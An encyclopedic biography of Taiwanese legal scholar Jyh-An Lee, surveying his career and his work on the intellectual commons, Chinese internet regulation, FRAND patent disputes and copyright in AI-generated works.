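# Jyh-An Lee: career and scholarship on intellectual property, the internet and artificial intelligence

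## Education, legal practice and academic posts

Jyh-An Lee (李治安) is a legal scholar from Taiwan who works on intellectual property (copyright, patents, trade marks and trade secrets) and on the law of the internet and artificial intelligence. In June 2026 he was a professor and Outstanding Fellow at the Faculty of Law of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), and founding Executive Director of the faculty's research centre for law and technology, the Centre for Legal Innovation and Digital Society (CLINDS), according to the faculty. On October 2, 2026 the faculty announced a new article, "The Law of DeepSeek", by Lee and the doctoral candidate Xuan Sun. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company.

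According to CUHK LAW, the courts and public bodies that have cited Lee's writing include the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, the UK High Court, the US Copyright Office and a dispute panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO). These citations are evidence of his work's reach, but not that the citing bodies agreed with it, since a court can cite an article to reject it.

### Taiwan, Harvard and Stanford, to 2009

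Lee earned a bachelor of laws from National Taiwan University in 1998 and a master of business administration there in 2001. The dates for this period come from his own curriculum vitae, from about autumn 2023. He was already writing about intellectual property as a business student. His thesis won a scholarship for work in that field, and his first articles, in 2001 and 2002, dealt with patents on business methods, including those used online.

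In 2000 and 2001, while he was finishing the business degree, he worked as an associate at LCS & Partners, a law firm in Taipei. He advised international companies on joint ventures, mergers, investments and financing in Greater China, and worked on offerings of shares and convertible bonds to investors abroad. He also negotiated for clients over patent and copyright claims and over licences. CUHK LAW fairly describes him as a former practising lawyer who specialised in technology and business transactions, though the job was junior and lasted two calendar years at most. It influenced his writing. A 2002 article he wrote with Yu-Hsin Lin treated business lawyers as "transaction cost engineers" who add value to a merger by making the deal cheaper to reach and enforce.

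Lee then served from 2001 to 2003 as a lieutenant and legal counsel with the army's 8th Corps in Kaohsiung, where he drafted and reviewed procurement and construction contracts and helped transfer technology from civilian institutions to the military. He moved to the United States and earned a master of laws at Harvard in 2004, a master of the science of law at Stanford in 2005, and a Doctor of the Science of Law (J.S.D.), a research doctorate, at Stanford in 2009.

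Lee's doctoral thesis, which set the direction of his research, examined the neglected role of nonprofit organisations in the intellectual commons, meaning software, text and other intangible works that anyone may use on stated terms. Lawrence Lessig, a prominent American scholar of internet law, chaired the committee. The other readers were Mark Lemley, who works on patents and other intellectual property, and Michael Klausner, who works on corporations. Stanford's John M. Olin Program in Law and Economics also supported the research. As a fellow there in the summers of 2006 and 2007, Lee studied the economics of nonprofits in open-source software and then in the wider commons movement. In 2008–2009 he did empirical research on commons institutions and open-access journals. His 2012 book is on the same subject as the thesis.

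Lee also worked directly for Lessig, as teaching assistant for the course "Rewriting Code" in 2005 and then, in 2005–2006, collecting data and analysing literature for Lessig's book *Code: Version 2.0*. Two of Lessig's projects, a theory and an institution, matter for nearly everything Lee did later.

The theory is the New Chicago School, an account of regulation that Lessig named in the late 1990s. It starts by identifying four constraints on what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Law works through the threat of punishment, social norms through the disapproval of others, and markets through price. Architecture is the way the physical or digital world is built. A wall keeps people out whether or not they know the law of trespass, and so does a password. On the internet the architecture is largely software, which is why Lessig's slogan is "code is law".

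Lessig turns this classification into a theory of government by adding that law can act on people directly or by changing the other three constraints. For example, a government that wants drivers to wear seat belts can fine those who don't. It can also fund a campaign that makes going without a belt shameful, subsidise insurers who charge belted drivers less, or require cars that won't start until the belt is fastened. An older group of Chicago scholars had pointed to norms and markets as reasons why law matters less than lawyers think. Lessig drew nearly the opposite lesson, that a state which understands the other constraints has more tools. He also warned that when the state regulates people through software or prices, they may not notice, and then they have nobody to hold to account.

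Lee continued to draw on the theory. In 2011 he gave a talk in Seoul titled "Filtering Online Content: 'Code is Law' in the Case of China", and in 2022 he published an article on biased algorithms with the New Chicago School in its title.

The institution is Creative Commons, a nonprofit that Lessig helped to found in 2001. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a text or takes a photograph, so a stranger who wants to reuse the work must normally find the owner and ask. A Creative Commons licence gives permission in advance, on conditions the author chooses from a short list. The author can, for instance, require reusers to give credit, forbid them to sell or alter the work, or require them to release their adaptations on the same terms. The licences depend on copyright, because a person who breaks the conditions loses the permission and becomes an infringer. Creative Commons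 works through national chapters as well as a central office, and is a good example of the subject of Lee's thesis, a nonprofit that maintains a commons.

### Teaching and policy work in Taiwan, 2009–2014

Lee returned to Taiwan after his doctorate and joined National Chengchi University in Taipei as an assistant professor of law in September 2009, with a joint appointment in its college of commerce. In August 2012 he became an associate professor there and an associate research fellow at the Research Center for Information Technology Innovation of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. He held both posts until July 2014. His courses included copyright, patents, Chinese intellectual property law and business negotiation.

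Lee worked at a law firm in Taiwan before Harvard and Stanford, and took up policy posts there afterwards, when he was an academic with a doctorate on the commons. He was legal lead of Creative Commons Taiwan from January 2011 to July 2013 and its public lead for the following year. From April 2011 to July 2014 he sat on the committee that advised the Taiwan Intellectual Property Office, part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, on amending the copyright statute. He also decided domain-name disputes for a Taipei institute and chaired the law and policy section of a rating board for entertainment software.

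He therefore advised the government on copyright while leading a body that aims to make it easier for copyright holders to waive some of their rights. The two roles are compatible, but they suggest that he favoured looser copyright, as do his Chinese-language articles from the period. In these he proposed restructuring the damages that courts award for infringement (2011), called the user of copyright works the "Cinderella" of copyright law (2012), and examined the safe harbour that shields internet service providers from liability for their customers' copying if they meet certain conditions (2014). In spring 2014 he also wrote on copyright reform for the Taiwan Association for Human Rights. None of this shows that his views became law, since he was one of many committee members and the ministry could ignore the committee's advice.

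In 2013 the Taiwan Intellectual Property Office proposed that internet providers block foreign websites devoted to infringement, but dropped the plan after internet users protested. That August, Lee, who was still on the office's advisory committee, gave a talk titled "The Failure of Taiwan Version SOPA" at the Creative Commons Global Summit in Buenos Aires. The title compares the plan to the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a US bill against foreign piracy sites that Congress had shelved in January 2012 after large online protests.

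### Hong Kong since 2014

Lee moved to CUHK in August 2014 as an assistant professor, a lower rank than he had held in Taipei. He became associate professor in August 2017 and full professor in August 2021, and the faculty made him an Outstanding Fellow a year later. He was deputy director of the undergraduate law programme from 2015, then its director and assistant dean for undergraduate studies from 2019 to 2021.

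He has also coached the New Ventures Legal Team, a legal clinic for start-up companies, since 2015, according to an earlier profile from CUHK LAW. The clinic works with the university's Pre-Incubation Centre and is the closest thing in his Hong Kong career to his work at LCS & Partners. It was still running in January 2026, when CUHK LAW reported a visit by the team to see patent analytics and laboratories.

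Lee now directs CLINDS, a research centre that David Donald, a CUHK law professor, founded in 2010 as the Centre for Financial Regulation and Economic Development to support research on commercial and business law. Lee was its director from October 2015 to August 2017, and the centre shifted its focus to law and technology in 2017. The shift coincided with a similar change in Lee's own work, though the faculty does not credit anyone in particular with it in its histories of the centre. He gave the earliest AI talk listed in his curriculum vitae, "Machine Creativity: Artificial Intelligence Challenges to Copyright Law", at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou in December 2017, almost five years before ChatGPT was released. Lee returned as director in August 2021, and the faculty relaunched the centre as CLINDS under his leadership on May 31, 2022 (CUHK LAW, 2022).

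According to CUHK LAW's *Centre for Legal Innovation and Digital Society (CLINDS)*, the centre is meant to support research in law and technology, bring in other disciplines and outside partners, draft policy proposals for governments in Hong Kong and abroad, and share the results with the press, law firms and business. Its steering committee includes an engineer. The faculty also lists seven people from outside, including Lessig; Frank Pasquale of Cornell, who writes on algorithms and accountability; and Jason Si, a vice president of the Chinese internet company Tencent.

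In practice the centre mostly holds events and runs joint research. CLINDS's *Annual Activities Report 2022* (2024) covers its first year, and its *Annual Activities Report 2023* (2025) covers the year to June 2024. Both list seminars, conferences and research projects, but no policy proposals. The European Union did, however, use work from one project, an article by Lee and his CUHK colleague King Fung (Dicky) Tsang on court orders that forbid a company to pursue a patent case abroad. The EU cited the article in a written submission to the WTO on June 8, 2023, in a case against China. The project then received money through the university's Outstanding Research Impact Award for 2022–23. That award is more informative than most of the others on Lee's list because it went to work that a party to an international dispute had used.

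Two other early projects covered the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) and Web3 (a loose name for online services built on blockchains). The Web3 project, a partnership with the University of Manchester, produced two conferences in 2023 and a book that Lee edited with Joseph Lee.

AI took up a growing part of the programme, and the speakers disagreed about it. In April 2023 Eliza Mik, who teaches legal technology at CUHK, gave a seminar on why language models would not replace lawyers. She argued that such models learn statistical facts about words, not facts about the world, and that none could solve problems that need common sense. In October 2023 the German jurist Michael Martinek considered proposals to make AI systems legal persons so that somebody would be liable for the damage they cause, and judged the proposals premature at best. In January 2024 Lutz-Christian Wolff, then the dean,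 said that AI already was, or soon would be, faster and more precise than human lawyers, and asked what valid reason remained for not giving it all legal work. Progress since then has supported Wolff's premise much more than Mik's claim about common sense.

The centre's main academic event is the Machine Lawyering Conference, which the faculty started in 2020. Lee sits on the committee that chooses the papers by anonymous review. At the fourth conference, in May 2024, speakers presented 27 papers from more than 90 submissions. Two of the papers that won a prize or an honourable mention were close to Lee's own research on copyright, one on hidden AI authorship and the other on whether generative AI copies at all. The fifth conference had 24 papers from more than 70 submissions, according to CUHK LAW's *The 5th Machine Lawyering Conference*. For the sixth, in May 2026, the committee chose 31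 papers from more than 130 submissions, according to CUHK LAW's *The 6th Machine Lawyering Conference*.

The topics in 2024 included generative AI, explainability and autonomous vehicles. The 2025 programme covered AI hallucinations and AI in banking supervision, and by 2026 speakers were discussing agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and humanoid robots. These figures are a fair measure of the centre's standing as a meeting place, but they provide little evidence of Lee's own views. His talks in 2023 were about fashion, digital tokens, the metaverse and Chinese intellectual property.

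Outside CUHK, Lee has continued the two kinds of public work he began in Taiwan. He has been legal lead of the Hong Kong chapter of Creative Commons since October 2018 and a panellist for the Asian Domain Name Dispute Resolution Centre since April 2016. The centre offers trade mark owners a cheaper alternative to court when they complain that somebody has registered their name as a web address in bad faith. A panel can order the transfer of the address but cannot award damages.

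Lee has held visiting posts at Singapore Management University (2017), National Taiwan University (2019) and the University of Tokyo (2020), each for one month according to the dates he gives. He held a longer visiting post at Washington University in St. Louis from August 2023 to June 2024. WashU Law listed his fields as intellectual property, technology and Asian law.

Lee's most recent large award is a 2025/26 fellowship from the Humanities and Social Sciences Prestigious Fellowship Scheme of Hong Kong's Research Grants Council. The scheme pays to release established researchers from their other duties so that they can write. Lee's grant is HK$999,995, according to *Professor Lee Jyh-An Received Funding Support from RGC’s Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) from New Asia College, the CUHK college to which he belongs.

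The college's title for Lee's project almost certainly combines the titles of two projects. It begins with "Non-Market Approach to Intellectual Property Law" and ends with words about school students and preventing something "Online". In the same round, Jessica Li of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University won a fellowship for a project that PolyU's *APSS Receives 13 Humanities and Social Sciences Prestigious Fellowship Scheme* (2025) lists as "Sexual Exploitation: A Qualitative Study Using Video Vignettes". The words about students make sense as the start of her title. The first part fits Lee's record, since he gave talks at Oxford and in New York in the summer of 2023 on a "Non-Market Approach to Intellectual Property in the Case of China".

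## Research on shared resources, the Chinese internet and patents

Most of Lee's work outside AI concerns the intellectual commons, internet control in China, or patents in international trade. Intermediary organisations play a large part in all three. Volunteers need a foundation to hold their copyrights, a government that wants to censor the internet depends on the companies that carry it, and phone makers rely on promises that patent owners made to a standards body.

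### Nonprofits and the intellectual commons

In *Organizing the Unorganized*, Lee (2010) argued that nonprofits supported most of the prominent online volunteer projects. The Apache Software Foundation supports a widely used web server, the Mozilla Foundation supports the Firefox browser, and the Wikimedia Foundation supports Wikipedia. Lee was responding to the many writers in the 2000s who thought that projects such as Wikipedia and the Linux operating system had made formal organisations unnecessary, because volunteers could find each other and divide up the work online. He interviewed thirteen officers from ten nonprofits and two companies, starting with organisations he knew and asking each person to suggest others.

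Part of these nonprofits' work is looking after property. Open-source licences let anyone use and change the software but, like Creative Commons licences, they depend on copyright. If a company breaks the conditions, somebody has to enforce them, and ten authors who each own a share of the copyright may never act together. The Free Software Foundation therefore asks contributors to its GNU project to assign their copyright to it. Contributors get back full rights to use their own code, and the foundation promises to keep the software under a free licence. A foundation can also own the project's name. Apache's founders wanted this so that they could discourage companies from selling something called "Apache Plus".

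A foundation can also sign contracts and answer for the project in court. David Kappos, a former IBM lawyer, told Lee that dealing with unincorporated projects was hard because "there's nobody to sign on their behalf". Brian Behlendorf, a co-founder of Apache, had worried that a patent owner might demand about $10 per copy from the programmers personally. Apache's foundation took over that risk. It also gave each Apache project a committee to manage its releases. The Linux Foundation sets a common standard so that programs work across different versions of Linux.

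A company could do all of this, so Lee used the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's theory of contract failure to explain why the organisations are usually nonprofit. The theory applies when people pay for something they can't check, such as when they donate to a charity that helps strangers far away. A company could keep most of the money without the donors knowing. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but can't distribute it to the people who control it, so they have less reason to cheat. Lee extended the theory to donated work. Programmers who write code for free want to know that nobody will later make it proprietary, and the ban on distributing profits reassures them. Lee called the problem that the nonprofit solves "collaborative failure".

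His best evidence comes from projects that began under a company. BeOpen.com hired the main developers of the Python programming language, but the Python community decided that the firm had its own priorities and set up a foundation. IBM gave up control of its Eclipse programming tools because, according to Kappos, no community would form around them while IBM was in charge. In 1998 the Norwegian company Trolltech gave a foundation the right to release its Qt software under a very permissive licence if the company, or whoever bought it, stopped developing the free edition.

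Lee's theory also explains why rival companies fund nonprofits. Kappos estimated that developing and maintaining a first-rate operating system costs about $1 billion a year or more. IBM spent about $200 million a year on Linux and shared the rest of the burden with others.

Lee saw less of a role for governments. They can subsidise research and overcome free-riding by compulsion, but well-organised lobbies sway them, and compulsion fits badly with a culture of gifts. He didn't claim that every project needs a foundation. More than 100,000 open-source projects had no legal entity at all, and the small group behind the Berkeley DB database easily agreed to form a company. Apache had two or three projects when it incorporated and about forty by the time of the interviews. The need for an organisation grows with the number of people involved and the variety of their motives.

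The interviews are weaker evidence than the cases, because most of the people who told Lee that volunteers trust nonprofits ran nonprofits themselves, and he didn't survey the volunteers. But later events fit his account. In August 2023 HashiCorp put its popular tool Terraform under a more restrictive licence, and within weeks a group of users and competitors had taken a copy of the earlier code to the Linux Foundation.

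Lee's 2012 book on the same subject, *Nonprofit Organizations and the Intellectual Commons*, also covers nonprofits' role in intellectual property policy. Phillip and Elizabeth Taylor of *The Barrister Magazine* praised its original perspective. Lessig called it essential reading, but he had chaired Lee's thesis committee.

Lee also responded to Richard Epstein, an American law professor who doubted that open source could last without formal governance. Lee agreed that large projects need governance and pointed out that many already had it. Lessig had argued that governments find it hard to control software when its authors are scattered around the world, but Lee noted that those authors become easier to regulate once they set up a central organisation.

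### Internet control in China

China's government controls the internet largely through central points of this kind. *Filtering Online Content in China* (Lee, 2012) described how the country's filter, the "Great Firewall", worked at the time. Users bought access from several thousand internet providers, which bought it from a handful of larger companies with connections abroad. Those companies connected their networks at three exchange points that the government ran. Foreign traffic therefore had to enter through a few gateways, where equipment compared each address with a blacklist and blocked any matches. A second kind of filter looked for keywords, such as the name of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, so officials did not have to list every new website.

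Lee used the system to test Lessig's claim that code can regulate behavior as law does. Law is mostly enforced after the event, as when police arrest someone for posting a forbidden text, which is expensive and attracts attention abroad. Filtering works beforehand, costs the government little and can be concealed. A Chinese user who tried to open a blocked page saw the same "site not found" message as one who had mistyped the address. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, told users that it had blocked a page and how to request access.

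Lee concluded that people regulated by code come to see its restrictions as natural. He inferred this from the filter's design, without evidence of what Chinese users believed, and many of them knew about the firewall and used software to get round it. His point about cost is stronger. Since he wrote, most web traffic has become encrypted, so a filter at the border can rarely read the words on a page and has to rely mainly on the site's name or address.

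Lee and Ching-Yi Liu, a law professor at National Taiwan University, took the legal side of the argument further in *Forbidden City Enclosed by the Great Firewall* (Lee and Liu, 2012). In *Censorship, Technology, and Bo Xilai*, Jeremy So (2012), then managing editor of the journal that published the article, summarised them as arguing that the technical barriers amount to de facto law. He compared this view with the news. Posts by Chinese users openly arguing about the fall of the politician Bo Xilai stayed up, while comments on the incoming leader, Xi Jinping, quickly disappeared. From this, So inferred that the authorities were deliberately tolerating the argument about Bo.

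The example also shows that a filter at the border can block a foreign page but can't delete a post on a Chinese website. To delete posts, the government needs the companies that run the websites, and the firewall helps bring foreign companies within its reach. Lee, Liu and Weiping Li write in *Searching for Internet Freedom in China* (2013) that Google launched a Chinese search service to stop the firewall from blocking or slowing its results.

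In such accounts, companies are mainly tools of the state. The Chinese scholar Hu Ling has since questioned that emphasis. According to Nishant Dilip Sharma's review of Hu's *数字架构与法律* (*Digital Architecture and Law*, 2024), Hu moves past Lessig's concern with citizens' rights and asks whom the code serves. Hu answers that it serves the technology giants, which own the infrastructure and profit from users' data and labour.

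Lee and Liu returned to the subject in 2016 with an article on real-name registration rules, which require companies to check users' identities before providing a service. The rules make people think twice before posting, though they don't block any text. The government said it wanted to get rid of rumours, pornography and terrorist material, but Lee and Liu wrote that the rules were also used to deter people from criticising officials or exposing corruption. They also warned that hackers could steal the identity records that so many companies now had to keep.

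China introduced a national online identity service in July 2025. People who sign up can prove who they are with a state-issued number or certificate, without showing their identity card to each website. This partly addresses the worry about hackers, since fewer companies need to hold the records. The service does not make users more anonymous to the government, and it could make it easier to track one person across many sites.

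The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, wrote the real-name rules into national legislation. Lee (2018) described its main duties in *Hacking into China's Cybersecurity Law*. They fall on "network operators", a term that covers almost any business that works online. Operators must keep network logs for at least six months and help the police and security agencies with investigations. Operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as banks and power companies, must also store personal information and "important data" in China, and pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad.

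Foreign companies objected that the law was vague and protected Chinese competitors. Lee shared many of their concerns. Storing data locally is expensive, and he argued that it may even weaken security by gathering the data in one place for hackers to attack. In response to the law, Apple handed the storage of its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a state-owned firm in Guizhou, while the Taiwanese computer maker Asus withdrew its cloud service from China.

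Lee argued that the Cybersecurity Law is so broad because the Chinese government defines cybersecurity more widely than Western governments do. Many other critics suspected that cybersecurity was a pretext for censorship. Western governments think mainly of technical threats, such as viruses and stolen data, whereas in China a text that threatens political or social stability is itself a security problem. In January 2018, for example, the Shanghai authorities shut Marriott's Chinese website and apps for a week under the law and advertising rules, after the hotel company listed Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan and Tibet as separate countries in a customer survey.

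Lee's evidence for this reading includes documents older than the law. A 2010 government white paper treated rumours, superstition and damage to the state's honour as internet security matters. In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct at the United Nations that covered information threatening other countries' stability. These documents make it unlikely that the government invented the broad meaning to justify the 2017 law. But the critics could still be right, since a government can sincerely believe that dissent is a security threat and still use the law to censor. Lee also accepted that the law might serve as industrial policy by reducing China's reliance on foreign technology.

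Several of the rules have changed since he wrote:

- **Personal data.** Lee objected that the privacy rules bound companies but apparently not public authorities. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 does cover state bodies, although they need not notify people where that would get in the way of their duties.
- **Data sent abroad.** Lee complained that the law left "important data" undefined. Under rules of March 2024, companies needn't treat data as important for export purposes unless the authorities have told them or announced that it is. The same rules exempt many smaller transfers of personal information.
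- **Penalties.** For failing in their basic security duties, ordinary network operators faced fines of up to RMB 100,000 (about $16,000) when Lee wrote. Amendments in force since January 2026 raised the maximum to RMB 10 million for breaches with especially serious consequences.

China also passed a Data Security Law in 2021. Margin Research's *China's Cyber Laws and Regulations* notes that the statute gives little detail on what makes a security assessment satisfactory. Companies have to look for that detail in administrative guidelines.

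### Patents and trade

A technical standard such as 4G lets any phone work with any network. It can make a patent very valuable, because a company that follows the standard has to use every patent essential to it. Standards bodies therefore ask the owners of these standard-essential patents to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise doesn't set a price. Patents are national, while phone makers usually want one licence for the whole world. When talks fail, each side looks for a court that is likely to favour it.

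The dispute between Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, and InterDigital, an American company that licenses wireless patents, went as follows:

1. In June 2020 Xiaomi asked a court in Wuhan to set a worldwide royalty for InterDigital's 3G and 4G patents.
2. In July InterDigital sued Xiaomi in Delhi for infringing its Indian patents, and asked the court to forbid further infringement.
3. In September the Wuhan court issued an anti-suit injunction. It ordered InterDigital to withdraw or suspend its request in India and not to seek similar orders elsewhere, with a fine of RMB 1 million (about $150,000) for each day of disobedience.
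4. In October the Delhi court forbade Xiaomi to enforce the Wuhan order. A court in Munich later issued an order of its own against Xiaomi.
5. The companies settled in August 2021.

Lee and Tsang published an article on such exchanges, "The Ping-Pong Olympics of Antisuit Injunction in FRAND Litigation", in 2022. According to Lee, they had called an earlier talk on the subject "An Endless Game of Ping Pong". The comparison fits because neither court outranks the other. Each can only threaten the companies, and a company with business in both countries may be unable to obey both courts.

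Their earlier article, "Unfriendly Choice of Law in FRAND" (2019), concerns which country's law decides what the promise means, a question that comes up before anyone can set a royalty. The patent owner made its promise to the standards body, not to the phone maker, and legal systems differ on when an outsider can enforce such a promise. Under the rules of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, French law applies, and it lets two parties create a right for a third. The English High Court applied French law in *Unwired Planet v Huawei* (2017) and held that Huawei could rely on the promise. In *Microsoft v. Motorola*, which involved other standards bodies, American courts let Microsoft enforce a similar promise under Washington State contract law.

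The European Union cited Lee and Tsang's research on anti-suit injunctions in June 2023, in a WTO case known as DS611. The EU had begun the case in February 2022, complaining that Chinese courts were using these injunctions to stop European companies from defending their patents abroad. WashU Law attributes the citation to the EU, whereas CUHK LAW attributes it to the WTO panel. Both could be right, as the panel didn't publish its report until 2025. The panel rejected the EU's main claims, but in July 2025 arbitrators on appeal found that China's policy on anti-suit injunctions broke WTO rules on patent rights. By then the EU had started a second case, over Chinese courts setting worldwide royalties without both sides' consent.

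CUHK LAW also lists the US Patent and Trademark Office, the US International Trade Commission (which can bar imports that infringe American patents) and a commission that advises Congress on China among the institutions that have cited Lee's work. It doesn't specify which works they, the Fifth Circuit or the UK High Court cited. They may have cited his patent and trade articles, or his work on copyright and Chinese internet law.

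Lee's "Forced Technology Transfer in the Case of China" (2020) dealt with one of the main issues in the US-China trade war. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of making foreign companies hand over technology in return for market access. China could usually do this without a law requiring it. In some industries a foreign company had to form a joint venture with a Chinese partner, which could ask for the technology as part of the deal, and officials could delay permits. China's defenders replied that the companies had signed these contracts voluntarily, so the dispute is about whether a company acts freely when refusing would mean losing the Chinese market.

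In 2018, Lee had already examined one possible channel, the security reviews under the Cybersecurity Law. It was unclear whether reviewers could demand a product's source code, and the rules provided no appeal for a company whose product failed. Foreign companies feared that their trade secrets would leak to Chinese rivals. In 2019 China repealed several restrictions on contracts for importing technology, and since January 2020 its Foreign Investment Law has forbidden officials to force transfers by administrative means. Informal pressure is still hard to prove, however, and a company that hopes to stay in China has good reason not to complain.

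Of his English-language articles, Lee wrote those on the commons by himself, three of those on the Chinese internet with Ching-Yi Liu, and the two on FRAND and conflicts between courts with Tsang. In 2022 he and Bui Ngoc Son compared cybersecurity law across socialist Asia.

Lee's most frequent co-author on Chinese intellectual property is Jingwen Liu. They have written about trade marks and fashion and, with Haifeng Huang, studied Chinese trade-secret lawsuits from 2010 to 2020. Lee and Yangzi Li have written about copyright, including China's first copyright statute, which the Qing dynasty adopted in 1910. *Intellectual Property Law in China*, whose second edition (2021) Lee wrote with Peter Ganea, Danny Friedmann and Douglas Clark, covers the field more generally. His more recent work on digital property includes a 2024 article on non-fungible tokens (NFTs), written with Jingwen Liu and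 Runhua Wang, and *Web3 Governance: Law and Policy* (2025), which he edited with Joseph Lee.

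## Copyright in works made by AI

In 2021 Oxford University Press published *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, which Lee edited with Reto Hilty, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, and Kung-Chung Liu of Singapore Management University. The book began, according to CUHK LAW, as a conference that the editors' three institutions held on November 28 and 29, 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out.

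Its nineteen chapters, by twenty-five authors, start with how machine learning works and go on to cover patents, copyright, the use of AI by patent and trade mark offices, software, data, competition law and whether an AI system could be a legal person. Anthony Man-Cho So, an engineer at CUHK, wrote the opening chapter and helped the other contributors with the technical side of theirs.

The contributors to *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* disagreed about whether AI output needs copyright. Andres Guadamuz recommended the UK's rule on computer-generated works as a model. Hilty, Jörg Hoffmann and Stefan Scheuerer concluded that "most AI applications lack a theoretical justification for creating exclusive rights". Mezei (2022), reviewing the book for the journal *GRUR International*, agreed with Hilty and praised the book's holistic approach and its attention to Asia as well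 as Europe.

Elisabeth Kasznar Fekete, a Brazilian lawyer who reviewed the book in the International Trademark Association's *The Trademark Reporter* (2023), liked the range of contributors and thought So's chapter especially useful for readers with no technical background. Neither reviewer found much to fault, though Kasznar Fekete remarked that constant technical change limits any analysis of the subject. She thought the book's concepts were still relevant after ChatGPT. That is true of Lee's chapter on a 1988 statute, but the contributors were writing before millions of people began making pictures by typing prompts, and much of the later case law is about what those people contribute.

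### Computer-generated works in UK law

Most countries give copyright only to works with a human author. The UK has had an exception since the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 (CDPA). Under section 9(3), if a computer generates a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work with no human author, whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" counts as the author. This copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year the work was made, whereas a human author's lasts for life plus 70 years. Ireland, New Zealand, India and Hong Kong have similar rules.

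Goold (2021) called the UK an outlier, with a rule designed to avoid the debate elsewhere about who, if anyone, is the author of a machine's work. Lee's chapter, "Computer-Generated Works under the CDPA 1988", discusses the problems that remain. According to Mezei, it examines originality and authorship under the Act and the unsettled reasons for protecting such works. Lee developed several of its points in *Copyright in AI-generated works* (Matulionyte and Lee, 2022), an article written with Rita Matulionyte of Macquarie Law School in Sydney.

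It can be hard to decide when a work has no human author. A novelist who types on a laptop is plainly an author, while someone who types "a fox in the snow" into an image generator probably isn't. Many users fall between the two, writing long prompts, rejecting dozens of pictures and repainting part of the one they keep. If that makes them authors, section 9(3) doesn't apply and they hold an ordinary copyright. Matulionyte and Lee don't say when a user becomes an author, but they stress how little control anyone may have. Developers often can't predict or explain what their systems produce, and users' contributions range from significant to negligible.

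It is also hard to say who made the "arrangements necessary". When Matulionyte and Lee wrote, British courts had applied the provision only once, in *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), which did not involve AI. Nova made a coin-operated pool game called Pocket Money, and the court had to decide who had authored the frames shown on the screen. Mr Justice Kitchin held that it was the programmer, who had devised the look of the game and the rules that generated each frame. The player affected the picture by turning a knob and timing the shot, but the judge found that he had contributed no artistic skill.

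Lee argues that *Nova* is a poor guide to AI. The programmer of a pool game writes the rules that produce each image, while a machine-learning system derives its behaviour from data. The people who supply the data, train the system or operate it may matter as much as the people who wrote the code. The article relies on Lee's chapter for this point. Users may also have more at stake than someone playing a pool game in a pub, because many want the output for their business.

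The last difficulty is originality. The CDPA protects literary and artistic works only if they are original, and courts now generally take "original" to mean the author's own intellectual creation. A work with no human author can hardly pass this test, which is one reason a contributor to the Kluwer Copyright Blog (2023) wrote of contradictions in the UK rule.

Lee responds by comparing these works with sound recordings and broadcasts, which lawyers call entrepreneurial works. The law protects a novel because of the author's creativity, but it protects a recording to encourage somebody to pay for making and releasing it. Matulionyte and Lee, again drawing on his chapter, put computer-generated works closer to entrepreneurial works. This explains well why Parliament might want to protect them, but the statute still lists them with novels and paintings and so appears to require originality.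 To fix this, Parliament would have to change the wording, or a court would have to read the requirement differently for machines.

### The proposal that the AI's owner should own the output

Matulionyte and Lee took their alternative from patent law. Stephen Thaler, an American inventor, had applied for UK patents on two inventions and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of both. The patent office refused, and in September 2020 the High Court agreed that an inventor must be a human being. In passing, Mr Justice Marcus Smith accepted that the owner of a thing generally owns what it produces, as the owner of a fruit tree owns the fruit. He also recognised that Thaler might have been able to claim to be the inventor himself, because he owned and controlled DABUS.

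The article reads too much into the judgment when it treats these remarks as support for an "AI-owner approach", which gives rights in a machine's output to the machine's owner. According to a summary of *Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* on the website swarb.co.uk, the judge held that no such rule about fruits applies to patents, and that Thaler's claim was bound to fail. Even the passage that Matulionyte and Lee quote on ownership contains the words "contrary to my conclusion". The approach therefore has to be justified as a proposal about what the law should be.

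Matulionyte and Lee begin their case for it by criticising the alternatives, using two Chinese decisions from 2019 as examples. In *Tencent v Shanghai Yingxun*, a Shenzhen court considered a stock market report that Tencent's program Dreamwriter had produced in two minutes. The court found human originality in how Tencent's staff had earlier selected the data, the templates and the conditions that would trigger an article, and it gave Tencent the copyright. Matulionyte and Lee object that this reasoning works only for a system whose developers plan the output closely, and many AI systems are opaque even to their makers.

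In *Feilin v Baidu*, the Beijing Internet Court considered a report with charts that a legal database had generated from a user's search. It held that neither the programmer nor the user was the author of the search results, but suggested that the user should still have some rights, since the developer had already been paid through licence fees and the user had more reason to circulate the report. Matulionyte and Lee agree with the court about the user's interest but point out that this user had merely typed "film" into a search box. They think a licence from a more legitimate owner would have worked just as well.

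An owner rule avoids these inquiries into who contributed what. The authors give several reasons for preferring it:

- **Certainty.** A court or a buyer needs to find out only who owns the system. The output can't fall into the public domain merely because nobody contributed enough to it.
- **Fewer joint owners.** If a musician makes a song with Google's Magenta and both have contributed enough to be owners, each may need the other's permission to license it. Where several companies own an AI system together, they at least know each other already.
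- **Access.** Owners will let others use their systems more readily if they keep the output. The authors borrow this argument from the patent scholar Ryan Abbott, whose example is IBM opening its Watson system to outside companies.

The first two arguments concern transaction costs, the time and money people spend finding out who holds a right and bargaining for it. Matulionyte and Lee also defend ownership by someone who has done nothing creative, because they base ownership on investment. Somebody who buys an orchard owns the apples without having planted the trees, and an employer owns what its staff write.

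Suppose a designer uses an image generator to make a tea label. A laboratory developed the generator and sold it outright to the company that now hosts it. The designer's prompt contributes too little to make them the label's human author.

| Rule | Who first owns the image | What the designer needs for exclusive use |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | The laboratory | A transfer or exclusive licence from a business they have never dealt with |
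| User | The designer | Nothing |
| Owner | The hosting company | A transfer or exclusive licence from the host |

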